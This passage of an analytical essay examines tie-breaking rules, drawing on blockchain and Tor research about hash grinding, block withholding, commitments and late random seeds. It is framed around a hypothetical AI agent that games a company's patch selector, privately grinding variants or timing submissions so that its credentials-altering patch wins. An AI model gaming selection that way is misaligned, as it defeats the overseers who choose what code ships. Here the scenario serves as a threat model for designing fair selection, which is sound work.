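Suppose the agent privately makes *G* variants of patch 7 and submits the one with the lowest hash. It competes with *k* independent entries, whose authors have each written one text and not searched. SHA-256 behaves closely enough like a random draw that all *G* + *k* hashes can stand for independent numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each is then equally likely to be the lowest, and *G* of them belong to the agent, so:

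P(agent wins) = G / (G + k)

Integration gives the same answer. Let *x* be the lowest hash among the independent entries, which has probability density k(1 − x)^(k−1). The agent loses if all its variants have hashes above *x*, which happens with probability (1 − x)^G. Averaging over *x* gives the agent's chance of losing:

∫₀¹ k(1 − x)^(k−1) (1 − x)^G dx = k / (G + k)

With nine independent patches, the agent's chances are:

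| Variants tried | Chance that the agent wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 90% |
| 891 | 99% |
| 8,991 | 99.9% |

Cutting the agent's risk of losing by a factor of ten takes roughly ten times as many variants, but even the search in the last row takes only a fraction of a second. The company can resist by finding more independent entries, since only the ratio of *G* to *k* matters. With 99 of them, 891 variants would give the agent a 90 percent chance of winning instead of 99 percent. But each new entry takes a developer an afternoon, and the agent can offset it almost instantly by generating more variants.

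If the agent can read the other patches before it submits, it can keep trying until it beats them all. The chance that it needs more than *G* tries is *k*/(*G* + *k*). This is one half when *G* equals *k*, so the median number of tries is *k*, or nine in this example. The average is infinite in this idealised model, and so a poor guide, because an independent entry occasionally has an extremely low hash by luck and beating it takes a very long search. But the agent needs more than about nine million tries only once in a million contests, and a laptop can compute that many hashes in seconds.

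The formula has the same form as for a fair draw in which the agent enters several copies of patch 7. In a draw, the agent has to submit the copies, so the company can see them and limit each party to one entry. That limit doesn't help under a lowest-hash rule, because the agent discards its losing variants in private and submits only one patch. To prevent this, the company would have to reduce each patch to a canonical form before hashing it, which works only for the variants it can recognise.

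The developers could search too. Each party's chance of winning would then be its share of all the variants tried. If nine developers try a million each and the agent tries ten million, the agent wins 10/19 of the time, or about 53 percent. The tie-break becomes a contest of computing power. Bitcoin's designer wanted such a contest for choosing who adds the next block, but it doesn't help choose the better patch.

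A hash does less harm when it comes late in a chain of criteria. In Yang and colleagues' patch selector, for example, an agent gains nothing from grinding unless its patch first ties on the measures of agreement.

### A permanent head start

Blockchains provide the best measurements of this problem. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers, called validators, maintain by adding batches of transactions called blocks. In older designs, one validator at a time proposes a block, but in a newer family, all the validators propose blocks at once, in numbered rounds, and each block refers to earlier ones. The blocks and their references form a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The software has to put the blocks into a single order, including those from the same round.

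That order is worth money. If two customers trade on the same automated exchange, the first gets the better price. A validator that knows of a large purchase can buy just before it and sell just after, at the customer's expense.

*Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (Mirzaei, Patel and colleagues, September 2026) tested six protocols of this kind: Narwhal-Tusk, Bullshark, Mysticeti, AlephBFT, Mahi-Mahi and Autobahn. An attacker couldn't forge signatures or break any of the protocol's rules, so it resembled an agent whose patches all pass the permission check. It could decide which earlier blocks to refer to, what to put in its own block and in what order, and when to send it. It could also bribe honest validators to make one of these permitted choices.

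The researchers ran the real software on networked machines, rather than simulating it, and recorded the resulting order. Most runs had 13 validators, four of them attackers. The researchers repeated each test five times and reported the median. Their main measure was the share of attacker-victim block pairs in which the attacker's block came first, which would be 50 percent in a fair order.

According to Mirzaei and colleagues, the papers that introduced these protocols require only that the tie-breaking rule be deterministic, so the programmers who wrote the software chose the rule. For Mysticeti, which runs the Sui blockchain, they sorted blocks from the same round by validator number. *Fair on the Surface* (Mirzaei and Amiri, July 2026), a closer study of Mysticeti, quotes a comment in the code that "any deterministic & stable algorithm works".

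Any such algorithm keeps the validators in agreement, but this one gives some of them a permanent advantage. Mirzaei and colleagues found that, with no attack running, validator 0 won 91.1 percent of its contests with blocks from the same round, while validator 12 won 7.9 percent. In the July study, low-numbered validators beat high-numbered ones about 89 percent of the time, and the lower-numbered validator had the advantage in all 78 possible pairs.

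The bias is easy to miss because the round number settles most comparisons before the tie-break applies. Over all pairs of blocks, including those from different rounds, the low-numbered group came first only 56.3 percent of the time. Mirzaei and Amiri suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the problem because they looked at averages like this one.

After Sui's validators agree on an order, the software sorts the transactions again by the fee each customer offered, highest first. In Mirzaei and Amiri's tests, this safeguard protected the victim only if the victim offered a higher fee. Most customers pay the same standard fee, and the sort is stable, which means that it leaves equal items in the order in which it received them. The low-numbered validator's transaction therefore stays in front.

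The company could make the same mistake by adopting a first-listed rule without noticing. Python's built-in sort is also stable. All ten patches pass forty tests, so a program that sorts them by the number of tests passed and takes the top one will return whichever patch the agent listed first.

### Replacing the number with a hash

Mirzaei and colleagues changed Mysticeti to sort blocks from the same round by hash instead of by validator number. This removed the stepwise drop from 91.1 to 7.9 percent across validators and brought every validator within four points of an even share. The change affected one line of code and didn't reduce the number of blocks the network processed.

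They then explain its flaw in a section headed "The Naive Fix is Grindable". A validator chooses the contents of its own block, so it can prepare several versions and send the one with the lowest hash. Against a single rival that doesn't search, *k* is 1 and the formula becomes *G*/(*G* + 1). With 64 versions, the validator wins 98.5 percent of its contests, and with 1,024 it wins 99.9 percent. The researchers calculated these figures and checked them by drawing random numbers, rather than by measuring attacks on the modified protocol. The figures apply only to contests between two blocks. Among all 13 validators, an attacker with 64 versions has a 64/76, or 84 percent, chance of beating its 12 rivals.

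By this reasoning the repair could leave the network worse off. A validator can't easily change its number, and everyone can see which validators the numbering favours. Under the hash rule, the advantage goes to whoever computes the most hashes, and the others may not know who that is.

Grinding can be very effective in running software such as AlephBFT. In each round, AlephBFT's validators sort the candidate blocks by hash to elect one. When attackers privately prepared several valid blocks and published whichever sorted best, the share of pairs in which the attackers came first rose from 49.94 to 96.39 percent. The attack broke no rules and had one of the largest effects in the study.

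The result depends heavily on a setting called the seed. AlephBFT sorts the candidate blocks by hash, divides the seed by the number of candidates, and uses the remainder as the number of blocks to skip, starting from the lowest hash. It then elects the next block. With 13 candidates and a seed of 0, it skips none and elects the block with the lowest hash. With a seed of 123, the remainder is 6, so it elects the block with the seventh-lowest hash.

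An operator sets the seed once, and the software's documentation treats the value as arbitrary. Mirzaei and colleagues tried seeds of 0, 123 and 456, and the attackers' success rate ranged from 0.4 to 96.0 percent, the largest change that any single setting caused in their experiments.

An operator who chooses 123 as the seed is protected only against attackers who look for the lowest hash, who then almost always lose. The seed is public, so attackers can instead work out which position will win and search for a hash that is likely to land there. When they did this, their success rate in the elections rose from 0.3 to 77.8 percent.

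A rough calculation shows why aiming at the middle works well. Suppose four attackers each find a hash very close to the halfway point, and the nine honest hashes are random. The attackers then fill four neighbouring places in the sorted list. They hold the seventh place whenever three to six of the honest hashes fall below the halfway point, which has a probability of 420/512, or 82 percent. The measured rate was slightly lower. Real rounds often had fewer than 13 candidates, so attackers also had to observe the round to know which position to aim for.

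Grinding is most powerful where the order depends mainly on the hash. Narwhal-Tusk also breaks ties by hash, but only after ordering blocks by other criteria. The same attack reached between 33.3 and 75.0 percent there, depending on the software's settings. These results varied a lot from run to run, so they don't show precisely how much grinding gained, but they are well below AlephBFT's 96 percent.

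The company's position is closer to AlephBFT's, because all ten patches tie and the hash alone decides the winner. The agent also has more time than a validator, which has to prepare its variants before the round moves on. The agent might have hours before the company chooses a patch.

### What a fairer tie-break leaves alone

Mirzaei and colleagues also tested whether a better tie-breaking rule would weaken other attacks on Mysticeti. In one attack, validators don't reference the victim's blocks. In another, an attacker publishes a block only in rounds where it is the leader, because the leader's block goes first in its batch. The table shows how often the attackers' blocks came first under three rules for ordering blocks from the same round.

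| Rule within a round | No attack | Leaving out the victim | Staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator number | 56.3% | 56.5% | 75.9% |
| Hash of the block | 53.7% | 54.8% | 75.9% |
| Order in which the software reaches the blocks | 52.7% | 53.5% | 75.6% |

The first column falls because the new rules remove an advantage that low-numbered validators used to get without doing anything. The last column hardly changes because a validator that stays silent gains by choosing which rounds to appear in, and a rule for ordering blocks within a round can't affect that. The gain from staying silent seems to grow from 19.6 to 23 points only because the starting figure is lower.

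Mirzaei and Amiri found a similar result with a stronger repair, which mixes each block's hash with a value from the leader's block. The repair cut the low-numbered validators' success within a round from 89.3 to 44.8 percent, close to an even share. Attackers who stayed silent still came first in 92.3 percent of all pairs, down from 95.7 percent.

These percentages overstate the benefit of staying silent, because a silent attacker publishes far fewer blocks. When Mirzaei and colleagues measured the value of the transactions that an attacker got ahead of, staying silent reduced that value by 67 percent. Still, the comparison shows that a tie-breaking rule can do little about choices made before the tie, such as which patches the agent writes.

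All these tests ran on private networks of at most 49 validators, so the percentages may differ on a public blockchain, but the bias follows directly from the sorting rule. Mirzaei and colleagues reported the numbering and the fee problem to the vendor in August 2026 and proposed a fix. They had received no reply when they submitted their paper.

### Ethereum's tie-break

Ethereum breaks ties with a hash, but the same weakness matters much less there. Its validators deposit coins and vote for the block they regard as the latest. When the chain splits, each computer adds up the deposits behind each branch and follows the heavier one. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) set out this design, with ties broken by the hash of the block header, a short summary of the block. In the specification reproduced in the Eth2 Book's *Phase 0 Fork Choice*, the winner is the block with the higher root, a hash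 that identifies the block, and a proposer can search for a high hash as easily as for a low one.

*Fork Choice in leanConsensus*, a guide by the software company LambdaClass to an experimental relative of Ethereum's protocol, describes the same rule. In its example, two blocks have three votes each, and the block whose hash begins with 7f beats the one whose hash begins with 3a because its hash is larger. The guide states that "the specific choice doesn't matter" as long as every computer applies the same rule, and Mysticeti's programmers evidently agreed.

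This is correct if the aim is agreement. Ethereum's computers ended up applying different rules in the spring of 2022, after its developers released a change to the way computers weigh branches. On 25 May, when about half the network had installed the change, the two halves disagreed about which branch to follow, and the network had to discard and replace seven blocks.

Agreement is only one thing people might want from a tie-break. In Dijkstra's terms, if R requires only that all computers end up on the same branch, every deterministic rule achieves R. But the choice of rule also affects whose branch survives, which R doesn't cover. Under hash ordering, a proposer who prepares 64 versions of a block would win 98.5 percent of exact ties against one rival who prepared a single version.

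Exact ties are probably very rare in Ethereum, which helps protect it. If 10,000 validators with equal deposits each chose between two branches by tossing a coin, the chance of an even split would be about 0.8 percent. Real validators mostly agree with one another, which makes an even split much less likely, and their deposits can differ in size. Ethereum also temporarily gives extra weight to a branch whose newest block arrived on time. This bonus equals 40 percent of the weight of the validators due to vote at that moment, and while it applies, the branches tie only if the votes differ by exactly that amount. There seems to be no published count of how often ties occur.

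Ties are more likely in small electorates. If ten validators each vote by coin toss, they split evenly about 25 percent of the time. Ethereum relies on ties being rare, but a small electorate can't, and neither can the company, whose patches routinely tie at forty.

An attacker might also try to cause a tie. *Two Attacks On Proof-of-Stake GHOST/Ethereum* (2022) describes an attack in which validators vote for both branches and time the messages so that half of the honest validators receive one vote first and half receive the other. Each half then sees its own branch as slightly ahead, and the split can persist. The attack works by deliberately keeping the vote close and the honest validators divided, so it doesn't need an exact tie or a favourable hash.

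Security researchers can avoid estimating how often ties happen by assuming that the adversary decides every tie. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) does this in its rule for choosing a branch, which has "ties broken by the adversary". As with Dijkstra's proof rule, any guarantee that holds under this assumption also holds under the real rule, however many hashes an attacker computes.

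### Hashing something the proposer can't rewrite

If the problem is that the agent controls the text, the company could hash something else, as some blockchains already do. *On the (in)security of Proofs-of-Space based Longest-Chain Blockchains* (Baig and Pietrzak, 2025) discusses systems in which each block determines a challenge, and a participant who can answer it well gets to add the next block. The creator of the current block can choose which transactions to include, so it can try many versions until one produces a challenge that it will also win.

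Spacemint, an academic design, splits the record into two chains, a remedy that Baig and Pietrzak call canonical. One chain contains only values that a participant can't vary, such as the answers to earlier challenges, and the software computes new challenges from that chain alone. Transactions and times go into the other chain, so changing them doesn't affect the next challenge.

The company could hash each author's account number together with the fault number, leaving out the patch. Rewriting patch 7 would then not improve the agent's position. But the agent could still work out in advance which faults it would win and save the longer credentials for one of those, as it could if the company rotated the order. It could also search again for a winning hash if it could keep opening accounts until one had a favourable number.

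The anonymity network Tor had both of these problems. Tor hides who is communicating with whom by passing messages through a chain of volunteers' computers, called relays. It also lets people run websites, called hidden services, without revealing where they are. To reach one, a visitor needs a short record called a descriptor. Some relays also act as directories and store these descriptors.

Biryukov, Pustogarov and Weinmann, in *Trawling for Tor Hidden Services* (2013), explain how Tor decided which directories stored which descriptors. Each directory had a cryptographic key, and the hash of its public key gave it a position on a circle of numbers. Each descriptor also had a position, which came from a hash of the service's identity and the date:

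descriptor position = H(service identity, H(optional password, date, copy number))

H is the hash function, and the comma means the software joins the items before hashing them. The service stored the descriptor with the next three directories around the circle. It published two copies at different positions, so six directories were normally responsible for it. The positions changed every 24 hours, which was supposed to move the descriptors around.

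Anyone who knew the address of a public service with no password could use the formula to calculate its positions for any future day. A directory's operator generated the directory's key, and could generate as many as they liked. In their conference talk *Non Hidden Hidden Services Considered Harmful*, Valsorda and Tankersly (2015) reduced the attack to a short loop: calculate the descriptor's position, then generate random keys until one has a hash that falls between the descriptor and the first real directory.

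This is the same search as for a winning patch, because the distance from the descriptor to a randomly generated key is uniformly random and the smallest distance wins. With *k* honest directories on the circle, an attacker who tries *G* keys takes first place with probability *G*/(*G* + *k*). Tor had just over 3,000 relays at the time, not all of them directories. Even against 3,000 directories, an attacker would have had an even chance of finding a suitable key within 3,000 tries. Taking all six places required more keys, which the attacker could find in the same way.

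Biryukov and colleagues showed that anyone who controlled a Tor service's directories could count how often people looked it up, or block access by withholding its descriptor. They studied services including the drug market Silk Road and the search engine DuckDuckGo. The agent has to win a single final choice, whereas an attacker on Tor could start observing requests after taking just one of the six directory places.

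Tor required a relay to run for at least 25 hours before it could become a directory, so an attacker had to choose a key more than a day before using it. This didn't prevent the attack, because the attacker could already calculate where the descriptor would be the following week. Making a proposer commit early helps only if something that affects the result is still unknown when it commits.

Tor's later design makes directory positions unpredictable in advance. According to the Tor Project's *Protocol overview*, the authorities that run the network's directory system jointly generate a random value for each period. The software combines this value with each directory's key to determine the directory's position on the circle. A key that lands beside the chosen service under one value lands somewhere unrelated under the next, so searching before the value is known achieves nothing. The waiting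 requirement also becomes useful, because if an attacker searches afterwards, the period may end before the new relay qualifies.

This is an early-commitment scheme with a late seed, and it protects the service only while the authorities keep producing the random value. The Tor Project's *Publishing shared random values* explains that if the value is missing, each user's software computes a substitute by hashing a fixed phrase with details of the period. An attacker can compute the substitute too, so anyone able to stop the authorities from publishing a random value could go back to choosing keys in advance.

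## Holding a proposal back until the tie can be won

Withholding means keeping back a finished proposal because of what its release would decide. An agent does this when it saves the longer credentials for a fault it knows it will win. Unlike grinding, withholding needs only one patch. The agent uses what it knows about its own sort key, or about its rivals' entries, to decide when to submit. Researchers have studied withholding most closely in Bitcoin, where releasing a proposal at the right moment can earn its author money.

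### How miners withhold blocks

In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block to the chain by varying the block's contents until its hash falls below a target. One succeeds about every ten minutes, and a miner with 10 percent of the network's computing power finds about 10 percent of the blocks. Each block contains a reference to the one before it. A miner is paid for finding a block only if that block stays in the chain.

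Sometimes two miners extend the same block at almost the same time, which splits the chain into two equally long branches. Miners are supposed to work on the longest branch they know or, in a tie, on the one they received first. The next block makes one branch longer, everyone moves to it, and the miner of the losing block earns nothing for it. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) reported that these accidental splits happened about once every 60 blocks. They later became rare because miners found a faster way to send blocks, and *Public Defense* (Zhang, 2019) counted only four in 2019.

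A group of miners, called a pool, can also split the chain on purpose. In Eyal and Sirer's selfish mining strategy, the pool finds a block, keeps it secret and starts work on the next one. If another miner then finds a block, the pool immediately publishes its own and creates a tie. If the pool finds a second block first, it leads by two. It reveals its blocks one at a time as the others catch up, and when its lead falls to one, it publishes everything. All the other miners switch to the pool's longer branch, and the blocks they found in the meantime earn nothing.

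Whether this is profitable depends on α, the pool's share of the computing power, which must be below one half, and γ, the fraction of the other miners' power that works on the pool's block during a tie. Under the first-received rule, γ is close to 1 if the pool can get its block to nearly everyone before the rival block arrives, and close to 0 if it is always late. The table shows what can happen from the time everyone agrees on one chain until they agree again.

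| What happens | Probability | Pool's blocks in the chain, on average | All blocks in the chain, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another miner finds the first block | 1 − α | 0 | 1 |
| The pool finds one block, then another miner ties | α(1 − α) | 2α + γ(1 − α) | 2 |
| The pool finds two blocks in a row | α² | 2 + α/(1 − 2α) | 2 + α/(1 − 2α) |

An honest pool would get a fraction α of all the blocks. Withholding therefore pays if the pool's blocks, averaged over the three cases, exceed α times the total. The pool falls short by α in the first case. It comes out ahead by γ(1 − α) in the second and by (1 − α)(2 + α/(1 − 2α)) in the third. Weighting these amounts by their probabilities and simplifying gives Eyal and Sirer's condition:

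α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ)

A pool that wins over none of the other miners in a tie needs more than a third of the computing power to profit. One that wins over half of them needs more than a quarter, and one that wins over all of them can profit at any size. The threshold exists because withholding is risky. Bahrani and Weinberg (2023) explain in *Undetectable Selfish Mining* that a pool that hides its first block may find neither of the next two and lose the payment it would have received by publishing at once.

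Because γ depends on the tie-breaking rule, researchers have proposed replacing the first-received rule. The main alternatives differ in what the attacker knows before releasing a block and what it loses by releasing late.

| Rule | What the attacker knows before release | What it loses in the tie by being late |
|---|---|---|
| First received | How fast it can reach other miners | Every miner that already has the rival block |
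| Uniform random | That about half the others will join it | Nothing |
| Smallest hash | Its own hash, and so its odds against any rival | Nothing |
| Deterministic but unpredictable | Nothing until a rival block appears, then the exact result | Nothing |

### Choosing a branch at random

Eyal and Sirer proposed that a miner who sees a tie should choose a branch at random. This fixes γ at one half however well connected the pool is, so the formula gives a threshold of 25 percent. Miners could adopt the change one by one, and each adopter would make withholding a little less profitable.

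That figure assumes the attacker keeps to Eyal and Sirer's strategy. In *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) instead computed the attacker's best response to each rule. Under the random rule, the threshold fell to 23.21 percent. Against attackers who could already win over half the miners in a tie, the random rule was worse than no change, because anyone above that threshold earned more under it than under the first-received rule.

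The random rule helps these attackers because it gives a late block a chance of winning the tie, which it would not have under the first-received rule. Suppose a pool with 25 percent of the computing power reveals a hidden block to create a tie, and another miner then extends the rival block, so that the pool's branch has one block and the other has two. Under the random rule, the best strategy that Sapirshtein and colleagues found for this pool is to keep working on its own branch, whereas an honest miner would switch to the longer one.

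The pool has a 1/4 chance of finding the next block, which ties the two branches at two blocks each. Under the first-received rule, the other miners already have the rival's second block and ignore the pool's. The pool must then find the following block too, so its chance of getting ahead in two steps is 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6 percent. Under the random rule, half the other miners switch to the pool's branch. The next block then extends that branch with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8, which raises the pool's chance of getting ahead to 1/4 × 5/8 = 5/32, or about 16 percent.

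The random rule also helps poorly connected attackers, who would lose most ties if arrival order decided them. It hurts very well-connected attackers, the kind Eyal and Sirer had most in mind, who would otherwise win nearly every tie. Whether the change is an improvement depends on which kind of attacker the network faces.

None of these thresholds is a guarantee. Sapirshtein and colleagues prove that when blocks take time to spread, an attacker of any size can gain by sometimes breaking the rules. Delays cause accidental forks, and a few grow long. A miner whose nine blocks trail a branch of ten would lose all nine by giving up, so it does better to keep going, hoping to find the next two. Such opportunities are very rare for a small miner.

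### When the attacker can see its own hash

If Bitcoin settled ties by smallest hash, a miner couldn't easily keep producing blocks until one had a low hash, because every valid block takes a great deal of computing to find. But once a miner has found a block, it can judge from the hash how safe the block is to withhold.

Valid hashes are spread evenly between 0 and the target. In Zhang's example, a single rival block has a 1 percent chance of beating a block whose hash is 1/100 of the way up this range and a 40 percent chance of beating one at 40/100. The attacker therefore hides the block at 1/100 and publishes the one at 40/100, a strategy Zhang calls selective block publishing.

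A short calculation shows how low the hash must be. Bitcoin adjusts its target to keep the chain growing at a steady rate, so miners eventually replace every discarded block, and the attacker finds a fraction α of the replacements. Knocking out a rival's block is therefore worth α of a block to the attacker, and losing its own costs 1 − α. Suppose the attacker hides a block whose hash is a fraction x of the way up the range, and another miner finds the next block. The attacker's average gain from having hidden its block is:

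(1 − x)α − x(1 − α) = α − x

If the attacker finds the next block itself, it can publish both blocks and lose nothing. Hiding a block is therefore profitable whenever x is less than α. An attacker with 5 percent of the computing power should hide any block whose hash falls in the lowest 5 percent of the range. Every attacker, however small, occasionally finds such a block, so the threshold is zero.

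*Voting-Based Semi-Parallel Proof-of-Work Protocol* (Doger and Ulukus, 2025) identifies the same weakness in Bobtail, a proposed alternative to Bitcoin's design. A Bobtail block combines a fixed number L of solutions to smaller puzzles, called proofs, so that blocks arrive at steadier intervals. The miner who found the proof with the lowest hash may assemble the block. Each proof records the lowest hash its finder had seen, and the assembler can't use any proof that records a hash lower than the assembler's own. The designers intended this rule to discourage miners from hiding proofs.

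Doger and Ulukus's attacker hides its proofs until L exist, including the hidden ones. If another miner has the lowest hash, the attacker releases all its proofs and loses nothing. If the attacker has the lowest hash, it releases only that proof and secretly starts on the next block. The other miners can't assemble a block unless one of them finds an even lower hash, so they keep working on the old block. When they succeed, the attacker publishes its own version of that block with enough proofs toward the next block to outweigh theirs, and their extra work is wasted.

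If the attacker's hash is a fraction x of the way up the range, the others need 1/x further proofs on average to beat it. As with grinding, a few extremely low hashes make the overall average infinite. When L is 50, the others need at most 50 further proofs half the time, but one time in ten they need more than 450.

The researchers simulated a million blocks with L set to 10, 25 and 50. They added a safeguard that let honest miners ignore the attacker's lowest hash if the block took too long. The attack still had a threshold of zero, although small attackers gained very little. Attackers with more than a third of the computing power earned more than a selfish miner in Bitcoin who wins every tie.

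### A result nobody can predict

The attacker can judge its odds in advance because its hash doesn't depend on the rival block. A deterministic but unpredictable rule removes this advantage by making the result depend on both blocks. In Zhang's version, the software combines blocks A and B into a single value, written A ⊕ B, and compares two hashes:

H(A ⊕ B, A) and H(A ⊕ B, B)

The block that gives the lower hash wins. A miner who has found A can't calculate either hash until B exists, and so can't tell whether A is safe to hide. In 2013, Quinn Harris suggested a rule of this kind to Bitcoin's developers. Under that rule, the relation between the two hashes determines whether the higher or the lower one wins. Harris preferred it to a random choice because all the miners would end up working on the same block.

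Under this rule, the attacker cannot know the result only until the rival block appears. It can then calculate whether its own block would win before deciding whether to release it. It can also still catch up from behind. In the earlier example, the pool trails by one block to two and has a 1/4 chance of finding the next block. That block wins the tie half the time, and every miner then moves to the pool's branch. If the block loses, the pool can still get ahead by finding the following one, so its total chance is 1/4 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4), or about 16 percent, the same as under the random rule.

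In *Lay Down the Common Metrics*, Zhang and Preneel compared the alternatives by finding the attacker's best strategy against each, using a method like Sapirshtein and colleagues'. One of their measures was chain quality, or how closely miners' shares of the final chain match their shares of computing power while an attacker tries to displace honest blocks. They rated uniform random, smallest-hash and unpredictable tie-breaking worse than first-received.

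The comparison depends on γ. In a 2019 talk, *Cryptocurrencies and (PoW) Distributed Consensus*, Zhang and Preneel ranked the first-received rule with γ at one half above the unpredictable rule, and the smallest-hash rule last. No alternative beat the first-received rule with γ at 0 for every size of attacker. But if γ is close to 1, the attacker wins nearly every tie under the first-received rule, and Eyal and Sirer proposed a random choice for that case. The ranking is consistent with their argument, but it shows that protecting against well-connected attackers weakens protection against others.

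Zhang attributes this to attackers using more information than honest miners do. An attacker acts on its secret blocks, the times at which others publish and the state of the network, while honest miners mostly rely on what anyone can verify from the blocks themselves. The first-received rule at least uses arrival time, which is a clue to withholding because a hidden block often arrives late. The three alternatives ignore arrival times, so they treat a block that its finder held back for ten minutes like one just found.

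Another approach changes more of what miners do when the chain splits. *Inertial mining* presents a protocol that does this without changing Bitcoin's block format, and proves that if the other miners follow it, a miner with less than half the computing power cannot profit from selfish mining or any other departure from the rules.

### Telling an old block from a new one

If miners could tell when a block was found, they could favour the newer of two tied blocks and reject the one that had been held back. They can't trust the time written on a block because its finder chooses it, and relying on an outside timekeeper would defeat Bitcoin's purpose of avoiding a central authority.

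*Tie-Breaking Rule Based on Partial Proof of Work in a Blockchain* (Sakurai and Shudo, 2024) uses near misses to estimate when a block was made. A near miss is a hash that isn't low enough for a real block but meets an easier target. If that target is 50 times easier, one appears somewhere on the network about every 12 seconds, and miners publish them all. Each new block lists the near misses its finder has known about long enough that everyone else should have them too. In a tie, the block with the longer list wins because it is probably newer.

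A hidden block's list is fixed when the attacker finds the block, while the lists on honest miners' blocks continue to grow. The attacker can't lengthen its list with near misses it kept secret, because a block loses the tie if its list contains anything the other miners haven't had for long enough.

Sakurai and Shudo calculate that, if every message reaches the whole network within 10 seconds and all honest miners use the rule, only about a tenth of those miners would build on a withheld block, however well connected the attacker is. The threshold for Eyal and Sirer's strategy then rises to about 32.2 percent, or about 31.5 percent if messages can take 20 seconds, compared with 25 percent under the random rule.

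Favouring newer blocks creates a different weakness, because an attacker can find a competing block after a rival publishes, and that block really is newer. Sakurai and Shudo's rule therefore ignores any block that arrives too long after the first. With a 20-second window, an attacker with 30 percent of the computing power has only about a 1 percent chance of finding a block in time.

Users might also discourage withholding by watching for it, since selfish mining leaves more discarded blocks than ordinary delays can explain. If people noticed, the price of bitcoin might fall and wipe out the attacker's profit. But Bahrani and Weinberg designed a version whose discarded blocks follow exactly the pattern that honest miners on a slower network would produce. In their simplified model, this version is profitable for attackers with between 38.2 and 50 percent of the computing power, a higher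 threshold than for detectable selfish mining.

### Deadlines and sealed entries

These thresholds don't apply to the company. They mark the point at which the gain from withholding a block outweighs the risk of losing it, when the block took real computing power to find and would have earned a payment. The agent can write a patch with almost no effort, and if it loses its chance with patch 7 today, it can include the same credentials change in its next patch. The agent may also need to win only once, whereas a miner has to profit on average over many blocks.

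Much of the profit from selfish mining comes from building a secret lead, an option the agent lacks. Patches for the same fault don't build on one another, so the agent can't get two patches ahead.

Unlike Bitcoin, the company controls the clock and can enforce a fixed deadline. The deadline should run from the report of the fault, not from the arrival of the first entry as Sakurai and Shudo's window does. Otherwise the agent could start a one-hour window by submitting patch 7 while the developer is asleep.

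If the company settles ties by chance, it should make a single draw after the deadline. Suppose it instead keeps one patch as its current choice and tosses a coin each time another permitted patch arrives to decide whether to replace it. An agent that waits until nine developers' patches are in then wins half the time instead of one time in ten. If it can submit again whenever it loses, its chance of winning within five tries is 97 percent. The random rule in Bitcoin also gives every late entry a new chance to win.

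A deadline doesn't stop the agent from reading the other entries while the list is open. If the shortest entry wins ties, for example, the agent could wait until the last minute and then try to submit one that is a character shorter than the developer's. Sealed submission prevents this. If the agent has no access to the company's inbox, the company can leave all the entries unopened until the deadline.

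If the company can't rule out that access, each party can submit a commitment instead. The developer joins her patch to a long random number, hashes the result and sends only the hash. After the deadline she reveals the patch and the number, and the company checks that they give the same hash. She can't switch to another patch, because its hash wouldn't match. Without the random number, the agent could guess likely patches and hash each one until it found hers.

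The company must also limit what the agent can do once the others have revealed their patches. If the agent may seal several patches and reveal only one, it can choose the one that does best against the others' patches, so each party should be allowed to seal only one. The agent could also refuse to reveal its patch, much as the attacker in Bobtail delays everyone else by refusing to assemble a block. The company should then drop that entry and choose from the rest. If the company restarted the contest instead, the agent could refuse whenever it was about to lose and get another try.

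Sealing hides the rivals' sort keys from the agent, but the agent still knows its own. Under a lowest-hash rule, it can submit patch 7 if the patch's hash is low and something harmless otherwise. To prevent this, the company needs a value that nobody knows until all the entries are sealed, like the random value in Tor's later design.

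## Random draws made after the proposals are fixed

A late seed is a random value that decides the order of the proposals, and nobody learns it until all the proposals are fixed. The agent therefore has to finish patch 7 without knowing how the draw will rank it. The company can run such a draw in five steps, where H is a hash function.

| Step | What the company does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
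| Fix the list | Decides who may enter, allows each party one patch, and publishes a numbered list | Entries that appear or vanish once the result is known |
| Take commitments | Collects from each party, by a deadline, a hash of its patch joined to a long random number | Rewriting a patch after the draw |
| Draw the seed | Reads a random value from a source that it named before the deadline | Searching for a text that will win |
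| Sort | Computes H(seed, commitment) for each entry and puts the lowest first | A lasting advantage for any position, length or spelling |
| Publish | Releases the list, the commitments, the seed and the program | An employee passing off a favourite as the winner |

The company then opens the patches in their sorted order and takes the first one that matches its commitment and passes the forty tests. If a party refuses to open its patch, the company moves on to the next entry.

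Private search no longer helps the agent, because the ranking depends on H(seed, commitment), which it can't compute until the seed exists. This holds whether the agent varies patch 7 or only the random number sealed with it. Against *k* independent entries, the variant it seals wins with probability 1/(*k* + 1), however many others it discarded. With nine independent entries, that is 10 percent. Under a plain lowest-hash rule, an agent that tried *G* variants had a *G*/(*G* + *k*) chance of winning, or 99.9 percent with 8,991 variants against the same nine entries. Its chance would return to that level if it learned the seed a minute before the deadline.

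### A committee drawn by lottery

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has long used a public draw of this kind. Its rules call for ten volunteers to be chosen at random each year as the voting members of the committee that nominates its leaders. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes a method that lets anyone check the result. At the time, about 100 people volunteered each year.

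The organiser first publishes a numbered list of the volunteers. The organiser also names the future events, such as government lotteries, whose results will supply the seed, and publishes the exact procedure for turning those results into names. Once the results are out, anybody can repeat the calculation, and Eastlake suggests allowing a week or so for this.

Eastlake's worked example has 25 volunteers and three invented sources. One lottery produces 9319, a day of horse races produces the winners 2, 5, 12, 8 and 10, and another lottery produces 9, 18, 26, 34, 41 and 45. The program sorts the numbers within each source and joins everything into one line:

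9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./

The program adds a counter to this line, hashes it, and divides the hash by 25. The remainder is 16. Since remainders start at 0 and the list starts at 1, the first seat goes to number 17, Lee. For the second seat, the program raises the counter by one, computes a new hash, divides it by 24, and uses the remainder to pick from the 24 people left.

The sorting step matters because newspapers sometimes report lottery numbers in the order drawn and sometimes in numerical order. If the rules didn't specify the order, the organiser could compute the result both ways and use whichever they preferred.

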